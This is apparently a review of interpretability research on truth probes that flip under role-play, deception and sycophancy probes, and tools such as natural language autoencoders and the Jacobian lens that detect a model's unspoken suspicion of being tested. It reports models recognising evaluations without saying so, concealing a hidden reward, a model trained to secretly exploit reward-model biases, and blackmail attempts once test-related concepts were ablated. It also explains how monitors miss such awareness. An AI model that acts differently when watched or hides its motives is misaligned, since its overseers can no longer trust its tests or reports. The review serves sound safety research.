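The margin falls from 5.5 to −3.0, so the probe now scores the wrong answers higher overall. A general shift towards "Yes" couldn't cause this, because adding 1 to every "Yes" score would lower the first difference by 1 and raise the second by 1, leaving the margin unchanged. The margin can be negative even if only some questions reversed, since one large reversal can outweigh several small positive differences.

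### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues tried a simple game before turning to long conversations. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, including one where the model states that the Earth is larger than the sun. Gemma's accuracy on general facts then fell from 99% to 11.8%. The probe's margin on held-out questions shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the examples. A probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed, and both results recurred in Qwen3 14B.

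Sound still can't travel through a vacuum on opposite day, so the reversal suggests that the probe had learned to detect the expected answer. In ordinary conversation, the expected answer is usually also the factual one, because post-training encourages factual answers.

Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set and kept the labels the same, to separate the expected answer from the factual one. Suppose the first entry of the activation is 1 for the expected answer and −1 for the other, and the second entry is 1 for the factual answer and −1 for the other.

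| | Factual answer | Non-factual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary context | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Opposite day | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |

In an ordinary context, either entry separates the answers. Across both contexts, only the second does, so the new probe must use it. Training on negated sentences improves truth probes for the same reason. But the control covers only one way of changing the expected answer, so a probe that works in this game may fail in others.

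### What reversed and what held

They then used the retrained probe on two longer conversations. One, published in earlier research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and eventually calls itself a god. In both conversations, the margin turned negative on the topic questions but stayed roughly the same on generic questions. Gemma's own answers followed a similar pattern.

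| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

The probe's direction still sorted general facts correctly, so its two ends can't have swapped. Instead, the answers about the topic moved along it. The reversal appeared in nearly every layer from about the 24th onwards, where the probe first became reliable, so it is a different failure from the inverted scores for negated statements that Poulis and colleagues found only in early layers.

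The contrast between topic and generic questions may partly reflect how the probe's layer was chosen. Lampinen and colleagues chose it partly by how well the probe classified generic questions within these same conversations, which favours layers where generic facts stay correctly classified. The ordering was the same in the other layers, so this probably isn't the main explanation. Gemma was also less accurate on the topic questions to begin with, at 78% and 86% compared with 99% for general facts, so some of the contrast could come from how firmly the model represents each kind of claim.

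The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the 4-billion-parameter model changed little. Contrast-consistent search, which finds a truth direction without labels, did no better than the supervised probe. In 70 of 100 runs, it found a direction that classified generic questions accurately before the conversations, but many of these directions did worse than chance afterward, even on generic questions.

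### Scripts, arguments and stories

Gemma hadn't written its side of either conversation. The researchers took existing scripts, changed the model's name to Gemma and presented them as real conversations. The result was similar when they reused the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. The reversal therefore requires neither another model's writing style nor Gemma arriving at the claims by itself.

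In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. The factuality readings swung back and forth depending on which copy Gemma was playing. Both speakers' arguments remain in the text throughout, so the topic or vocabulary of the conversation as a whole can't easily explain the swings. Emotion vectors also follow the current speaker.

Stories had much less effect. In one test, the model wrote science fiction about a civilisation inside the sun at the user's request, and the readings for related questions hardly changed. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed the readings somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts more when the text casts it in a role than when the pretence is explicit.

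However, the stories also differed from the conversations in subject, length and number of turns. A fairer comparison would present the chakra script as a play that the user had requested, which would change the framing but keep the wording nearly the same.

An added exchange could also partly undo the chakra reversal. In it, the user told the model that it was under evaluation and asked it to review its answers, and the scripted reply criticised them. The margin on chakra questions then moved part of the way back towards the correct answers. The margin on generic questions shrank, which the researchers hadn't expected, although Gemma still answered about 95% of them correctly.

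### Steering at different turns

For steering, Lampinen and colleagues used a different direction, computed at the last token before the answer, where it predicted whether the correct answer was "Yes". With no conversation beforehand, steering along it made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes", as intended. After the chakra conversation, the same intervention made Gemma more likely to answer "No", but after the consciousness conversation it still favoured "Yes".

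An intervention tested at the start of a conversation can therefore backfire later, and one that works in one long conversation may fail in another. The result gives little evidence about the direction that reversed, which came from a later token. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether that direction influences what the model does.

### Three readings of the reversal

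The probe may track what the model's current character believes, which is close to Lampinen and colleagues' interpretation. It may instead track what the model treats as true after taking the conversation as evidence. Or it may have measured something else all along that usually accompanies factuality, such as which answer fits the preceding text.

| What the probe tracks | Prediction | Results that fit | Results that don't |
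|---|---|---|---|
| The current character's view | Readings change with the speaker and recover once a role ends | Two-sided argument, stories | Historical roles (below) |
| The model's view, updated on the context | Claims by any speaker count, and the change lasts | Partial recovery after the correction | Two-sided argument |
| The expected answer | Readings reverse whenever the model's answers do | First probe on opposite day, chakras | Retrained probe on opposite day |

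Truth probes respond to evidence in the text. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 and OLMo models a premise, such as that four children are playing in water, followed by a hypothesis, such as that the children are wet. The premise changed the probe's score for the hypothesis. Moving the premise's activation along the truth direction also changed that score, so the direction seems to play some part in the inference. But irrelevant premises often changed the scores too, which wouldn't happen with careful belief updating.

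In the two-sided argument, accumulating evidence should change the readings gradually, or not at all if the arguments balance. It shouldn't make the readings alternate as the speaker changes, unless the latest message has far more influence than everything before it.

The retrained probe is evidence against the simplest version of the third reading, because it still favours the right answer on opposite day, when the expected answer is the wrong one. It may, however, have learned an exception for that single prompt. The original probe, trained without opposite day, behaved much the same in the two long conversations, so retraining changed little about what the probe measures there.

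Another difference between a character's view and an expected answer fits all of these results. A speaker playing opposite day gives false answers but presumably knows the right ones, whereas the character who praises chakras seems to believe what they say.

### Political and historical roles

In the long conversations, the character has already stated many of its views. A probe's output could therefore reverse because the probe detects whether an answer agrees with the speaker's earlier statements, even if the model has no representation of the character. Assigning the role with a short prompt avoids this problem.

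In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained truth probes on Llama 3.1 8B with no role assigned, using uncontroversial statements based on Wikipedia. They then applied the probes to 360 statements about disputed topics such as election fraud, both with no role and with the model told to respond "as an American liberal Democrat" or "as an American conservative Republican". For statements that liberals tend to endorse, an ordinary linear probe gave a median probability of truth of 86% with no role and 98% with the liberal role. With the conservative role, the median fell well below 50%. Accuracy on ordinary facts stayed high in both roles, much as results for generic facts stayed stable in the conversations.

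The two prompts differ by only two words and state no opinion on any of the topics, so agreement with earlier statements can't explain the change. A probe could still respond to associations between "conservative Republican" and particular claims. The readings also matched the model's behaviour where it didn't adopt the role's views. Even when playing a conservative, the model rarely denied climate change, and the probes still rated many conservative claims as untrue.

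The main evidence against the first reading comes from roles based on historical people. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters, including Darwin. They tested claims the character would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light. They scaled the scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

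Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character as Darwin raised the score for Darwin's mistaken claims by only 0.05. The model identified itself as Darwin 98% of the time. But when a user replied that many experts disagreed, it stood by the claims in 14% of cases, often retracting them while still in character. Prompts and biographical examples also had little effect on the score. The model seems to have played Darwin without representing his errors as true.

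More intensive character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62% of the time. Fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment raised the score for false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. Whether a role changes the score therefore seems to depend on how the model acquired the role.

The two sets of results may also differ because they involve different kinds of claims. Darwin's errors contradict settled science, whereas the questions about consciousness and politics are disputed, and Gemma was unsure about chakras from the start. The placement of the claims doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results whether the claims were in the user's message or the model's own reply. A long conversation in which the model plays Darwin and repeatedly defends the aether could settle the matter. If the readings for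 the aether reversed, the conversation would matter more than the kind of claim.

### Could the text alone produce the reversal?

Lampinen and colleagues don't compare their probe with a predictor that sees only the text. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* for a related probe, also in Gemma 3 27B. They trained the probe to predict which of two tasks the model would choose, and found that it also separated true statements from false ones. Their baseline was a second probe trained on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that summarises a text as a list of numbers.

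They measured the average score for replies to harmful requests minus the average for replies to harmless ones.

| | Default Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | 1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, Gemma's probe rated harmful replies higher, but the encoder's probe still rated harmless ones higher. Gemma's reversal therefore goes beyond what the encoder baseline could get from the same conversation. With a prompt to lie, however, both probes reversed their ratings of true and false statements, so a reversed truth reading doesn't by itself reveal anything specific to Gemma.

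The same baseline would be useful for the chakra conversation and the two-sided argument, since both scripts make each speaker's position clear. If the encoder also showed a reversal, Gemma might still have a representation of its character, because an encoder of this size may infer the speaker's view too. The case that Gemma represents a character would be much stronger if the encoder showed no reversal.

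On current evidence, the first reading best fits the conversations and the political roles. But it doesn't apply to all role-play, because a model can speak as a character without representing that character's views as true.

### Probes in persona coordinates

A monitor trained on the default Assistant may not work when the model plays another role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness differs depending on which persona the prompt assigns, and that these differences correspond to changes in how well probes work.

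One possible remedy is to build the probe from differences between roles. In a test from May 2026, researchers prompted Llama 3.2 3B to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They computed a vector for each character and found the principal components of these vectors, as Lu and colleagues did for their map of roles. The first component separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones. They then trained a probe on each activation's coordinates along these components instead of on the raw activation. They did the same for sycophancy. Across ten datasets, these probes generalised better than probes trained on the raw activations.

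The advantage might come from using fewer dimensions rather than from the personas. A probe with thousands of weights can fit quirks of its training set, and almost any sensible reduction in dimensions removes some of them. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* used ordinary principal components of the training activations in Llama 3.1 8B, with no personas. On three unfamiliar deception datasets, probes restricted to a small subset of these components did nearly as well as probes trained on the test data. This subset is hard to choose in advance. The paper had a language model score each component based on the examples that activated it most and least, and the scores identified some of the components that transfer.

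No one has tested either approach on a conversation in which the model's role changes. Persona coordinates keep the directions along which roles differ, so a factuality probe built from them could be even more sensitive to the role than the original probe. Running such a probe on the chakra conversation would test this.

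## The unspoken belief of being tested: turning activations into words

Developers test language models to learn how they will behave in real use, so a test is less informative if the model recognizes it and behaves differently. Some models say when they suspect a test, as the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often does in the blackmail scenario. But a model could also represent that it is being tested and never mention it, and then the only evidence would be in its activations.

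A model's belief that it is being tested is hard to isolate because tests look different from ordinary conversations. Test questions may have lettered options, and test scenarios may present a motive for misconduct and an opportunity for it within a few emails. A probe that separates tests from real conversations could be detecting any of these signs. Controls can't remove the problem entirely, because the model usually has no evidence that it is being tested except how the prompt looks. Researchers therefore need to distinguish a representation of the signs, such as an exam format, from a representation of the conclusion that the conversation is a test.

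In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two methods that translate activations into words without starting from a chosen concept, and applied both to this problem.

### From an activation to a description and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the first method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

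The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description and contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace that token's embedding with the activation. An unmodified copy of Claude writes nonsense in response, because it was never trained on middle-layer activations in that position. The verbalizer and reconstructor therefore need a warm-up, for which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarized what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write the summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

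After the warm-up, nobody supplies correct descriptions. The verbalizer writes a description z of an activation h, the reconstructor turns z into an activation R(z), and training reduces the error

L = average of |h − R(z)|².

Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to bring R(z) closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. A description that leads to a smaller error gets a higher reward, which makes the verbalizer more likely to write similar descriptions. A penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour helps keep the text readable.

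The quality measure is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstructions account for, like R² for a probe. It was 0.3 to 0.4 after a typical warm-up and 0.6 to 0.8 for the finished NLAs.

### What the descriptions turned up in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. They referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions named that language long before the reply began and rarely named other foreign languages.

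Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples were faulty because the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. They searched the training data and found such examples. The search didn't depend on the NLA, so the finding is good corroboration of at least the general theme of the descriptions.

In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer in advance. Attribution graphs, which trace an output back to sparse autoencoder features, supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced its answer more than the tool's result did.

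In a third case, the researchers tested a description by intervening on the model. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two resulting activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. The edit changed only the part of the description about the reward, so it's hard to explain the effect as a direct push towards certain words. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not recur when the researchers used the public interface.

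### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate "substantial", and it stayed roughly flat during training even though the reconstructions improved.

In one of their examples, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description said it referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source the text never mentioned. The reconstructor has to produce an activation for Korean history, and the wrong title may help it do that about as well as a true statement would. Deleting true statements from descriptions increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, but deleting false statements on the right topic increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. So training rewards relevance, and it rewards truth only to the extent that true statements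 tend to be relevant.

The researchers found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than those about names, quotations and other details. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more often true. But these checks all concern what the text says, and there is nothing similar to check a claim that the model suspects a test against.

The two models could also develop a private code, in which the reconstructor interprets words differently than a human reader would. There is little sign of this so far, since paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered reconstruction quality only slightly.

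A bigger worry for test awareness is that the verbalizer may add its own inferences. It is a copy of Opus 4.6 and has presumably learned about safety tests. If the activation represents only an AI, an affair and a planned shutdown, the verbalizer could add "safety evaluation" because it associates that combination with such tests. The reconstructor could then turn that phrase back into roughly the right activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer things that the activation does not contain. They consider this less likely than with a model given the whole conversation, because the verbalizer receives only one activation.

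The same question applies to their test on a model with a hidden objective. Earlier researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented study of biases in reward models, which score responses during training. They then taught it to exploit those biases secretly. An AI agent with access to an NLA could sometimes discover this objective without seeing the training data. Noqta, a website that summarized the results, reports a success rate of 12% to 15%, compared with less than 3% for other tools. But the researchers had built the NLA from the misaligned model, so the verbalizer had also learned about the invented study. Giving this verbalizer activations from a normal model would show how often it mentions the biases anyway.

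### Varying the look of a test

In a version of the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But an NLA description of one of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure such cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if a grader model found a reference to a test in any of them.

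They then compared tests with real use and, separately, made the tests look more realistic. For example, they rewrote an exam question about identifying a chemical compound as a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The table groups their comparisons by whether each conversation was a test or real use and roughly what it looked like, and gives the share of transcripts that counted as test-aware.

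| | Looks like a test | Looks like ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Is a test | Original tests: above 5% for 10 of 16 | Rewritten tests: the same or lower for all 11 |
| Is real use | Harmful requests and attempts to bypass safeguards: low | Coding sessions: 4% |

In seven of the ten tests where the rate was above 5%, the model never said it suspected it was being tested. According to Noqta, the rate was about 26% on a coding benchmark and 16% on tests of destructive actions in code, but under 1% in conversations with ordinary users.

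The lower left cell is the most useful because it shows that harmful content alone can't explain the higher rates. Real harmful requests resemble safety tests in content, but they rarely counted as test-aware. They probably lack other signs of a test, though, such as the staged coincidences of the blackmail scenario. The rewritten tests show that the measure depends on how a prompt looks, which we would expect whether it tracks the model's suspicion or tracks exam formats directly.

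Some of the grader's decisions support the second explanation. It counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, although a model can recognize a benchmark's format without concluding that it is being tested. Both flagged coding sessions were about designing tests, so the topic of testing can also trigger the measure. A better experiment would keep the exam question word for word and add a line saying that a student is practising with old papers, which should change the model's conclusion without changing the format.

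In a third comparison, the researchers took Opus 4.6's activations for a prompt saying that it was being tested, subtracted those for a matched control prompt, and steered the model with the difference. Steering towards testing raised the measured awareness in all six tests they tried, and steering away lowered it. This shows that the NLA can read the direction the researchers added, but not that the direction represents a belief, because a mere mention of testing might produce a similar direction.

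Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the percentages themselves mean little. With 50 descriptions per transcript, a false alarm in one description out of 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA detected suspicion of a test less often than the model's output expressed it, and even tokens next to an explicit statement of suspicion had descriptions that did not mention a test.

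None of these comparisons includes a predictor that uses only the text, such as another language model that rates how much each transcript resembles a test.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the second method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Unlike an NLA, it doesn't use a second language model, which could invent details.

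The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it used the same directions as the last one. The J-lens first estimates how each direction in a middle layer affects the final layer. If one changes an activation h at layer ℓ and token t very slightly, the final activation at the same or a later token t′ changes in proportion. A matrix called the Jacobian records these proportions. Averaging it over 1,000 pieces of text, and over all pairs of tokens in them, gives

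J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ at or after t.

The lens multiplies h by this matrix and then applies the model's usual unembedding. Averaging matters because a direction could promote the word "court" in one sentence for incidental reasons. With averaging, a direction gets a high score for the word only if it promotes the word across many contexts.

Suppose again that activations have two entries, and that the unembedding list is (2, 0) for "court" and (0, 2) for "apple". Suppose also that raising the second entry of a middle-layer activation by 1 raises the first entry of the final activation by 1, and that raising the first entry raises the second by 1. The Jacobian therefore swaps the two entries.

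| Activation (0, 3) | After the matrix | Score for "court" | Score for "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (0, 3) | 0 | 6 |
| J-lens | (3, 0) | 6 | 0 |

Each word in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector at each layer, which is the direction that most raises the word's score. In this example, the vector for "court" is (0, 2). The J-space is the set of activations that are sums of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

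On prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, the J-lens finds the step more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it lists "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, so it is unlikely that the "ant" vector simply contained the answer 6.

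### A small set of reportable representations

The J-space never accounts for more than about 10% of the variation in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model nevertheless uses it to report concepts and reason with them, while much other processing bypasses it.

To test this, they computed concept directions without the J-lens and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They then swapped one concept for another using only one of the two parts. In the first experiment, the model named something it had been asked to think of, such as a sport, and a swap counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In the second, the model answered questions that required an intermediate step it didn't state, and a swap counted as a success if the answer changed to match the new concept.

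| Experiment | J-space part's share of variance | J-lens vectors | J-space part only | Remainder only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | 6–7% | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| Intermediate step | 10–15% | 60% | 61% | 28% |

Even the remainder's modest effect mostly passes through the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed, the effect fell to zero in the first experiment and to 6% in the second.

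They also looked for tasks that don't need the J-space. They replaced the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a well-known author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must also represent the language in a form that this swap doesn't change.

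Part of the case for a special role follows from how the lens works. J-lens vectors are by definition the directions with the strongest average influence on words, so it is unsurprising that they control what the model reports. The researchers acknowledge this for reports and rely more on evidence from the model's reasoning. The comparison with the remainder is also somewhat unequal. A concept direction computed from averages may contain a lot of irrelevant variation, nearly all of which ends up in the remainder, so when the researchers scale both parts to the same size, the remainder may carry much less of the concept. A useful control would be another small part of each direction, chosen for its strong influence on later layers but not for its link to words.

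The lens is also limited to concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attempt to slip instructions into the text a model reads, appears as two separate words. The lens doesn't show how concepts relate to one another either. "User", "test" and "fake" could mean that the user is running a fake test or that the test uses a fake user.

### Removing the idea of a test

When Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario, the J-lens listed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail" before the model had written anything. It also listed "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues collected about 30 words of this kind, including "simulation" and "scenario", and ablated their directions at every token in the middle layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

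| | Model says it suspects a test | Model attempts blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 71% | 0 of 180 |
| Test-related words ablated | 3% | 13 of 180 |

This is the best evidence here that a model uses a representation of being tested, because the NLA comparisons measured awareness without changing it to see the effect on behaviour. In most runs, the ablated model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend only on suspecting a test.

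The words are not specific to tests, though. "Fake" and "fictional" would also help a model recognize a short story, and a model that treats a scenario as fiction might behave differently for that reason. The main comparison is also with an unedited model, rather than one with the same number of unrelated words removed that the lens lists equally often. Finally, the unedited model often stated its suspicion, so the experiment is weaker evidence about models that suspect a test but don't say so.

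### Danger and role-play through the lens

The J-lens also bears on two earlier disputes. The first is whether the emotion vectors represent fear or danger when a user reports an overdose of Tylenol. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a similar message while Claude was still reading the user's words. The lens listed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for a dose of 8,000 mg, and "safely" and "safe" for 1,000 mg. These words describe danger rather than anyone's fear. In the base model, the lens listed words such as "pain" for both doses, so post-training seems to make the model start forming the Assistant's assessment while it reads the user's message.

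The other dispute is whether an assigned role replaces the Assistant. The researchers gave Claude 40 characters to play and applied the lens at the token that marks the start of Claude's turn. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high there, though not when Claude spoke as itself and not in the base model. This suggests that the model keeps track of when it is playing someone else. A simpler possibility is that post-training teaches Claude to put disclaimers before fiction. The lens would list "disclaimer" in either case, because it measures what a model is disposed to say.

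### The workspace and consciousness

Global workspace theory holds that the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel, mostly unconsciously. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that all these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to this workspace. As evidence of sharing, they replaced one country's vector with another's and found that the same swap could change the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, so the sharing is far from complete.

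The researchers also list differences from the brain. In the theory, signals loop back and forth between brain regions, but a transformer passes each activation through its layers once. The researchers found no clearly separate specialized processes, and they don't know whether concepts compete to enter the J-space as sharply as the theory requires.

Their claim concerns access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning and report. They take no position on whether a model has experiences. When they partly ablated the J-space, Claude's descriptions of its own processing became flatter and more mechanical, and its descriptions of other people's experiences became flatter too. The J-space therefore supports writing about experience in general, so this result gives little reason to think that Claude has experiences.

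Bergmann (2026) reports in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* that many readers nevertheless took the paper to mean that Claude is conscious. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see several close similarities to the human workspace, discuss the limits of the comparison and propose further tests based on experiments with people. Another commentary, *J-Space* (2026), discusses what is new in the paper, since Anthropic had already traced hidden reasoning steps and planned rhymes in an earlier Claude model. The new claim is that such concepts share one format, which many parts of the model can read.

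### Can a model report its own representations?

The simplest way to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested would be to ask it, but its answer might be either a description of an internal state or a plausible guess based on the conversation. People's reports about themselves raise a similar problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), some scholars link introspection closely to consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion.

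In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised concept injection to separate the two kinds of answer. The researcher steers the model with a vector for a concept such as bread while asking whether it notices an unusual thought. The text never mentions bread, so the model can't get the right answer from the text alone. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that some models could notice and name the injected concept, with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally doing best. According to Space Daily, Claude Opus detected about one injection in five and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

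The model can answer correctly in this experiment without introspecting. The injected vector makes it more likely to say "bread", and a question about an unusual thought gives it an opportunity to say the word. A strong injection might also make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. The trials without an injection don't rule this out, because this bias would appear only when a vector is injected. A better control would inject the same vector and ask unrelated questions to which the answer is "no".

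Gurnee and colleagues tried a version with J-lens vectors. They injected the vector for one word while the model read the user's message, and in most trials the model later named that word. It didn't say the word earlier in its reply, so the vector did more than push the model to say the word at every opportunity. But the researchers had begun the reply with a statement that the model had detected a thought, so the model only had to name it. Without any injection, the model most often said "elephant", which the lens also listed while the model was reading the message.

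Some models may detect an injection even when their answers deny it. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's answers denied any injection, but the logit lens showed signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection might work, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives increased by only 0.6%. The model's choice among nine concepts then carried 1.05 bits of information about which one had been injected, up from 0.61. Always choosing correctly among nine equally likely concepts would give about 3.17 bits, so the model did well above chance but was often wrong.

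*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of this research and repeats the experiments on a wide range of models. It also examines how a model's tendency to deny having mental states affects its answers, and tests explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller finds the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. The review doesn't settle the question for the largest Claude models, which outsiders can't examine in the same way. Shiller argues that researchers with access to those models now have to show that the models are different.

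Part of the disagreement is about what counts as introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with no more computation. They asked models about their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choice is. The models appeared to introspect under a looser definition but did not meet this one. By the same standard, a model that correctly says it suspects a test is introspecting only if another model, reading the same transcript and using no more computation, could not have predicted that suspicion just as well.
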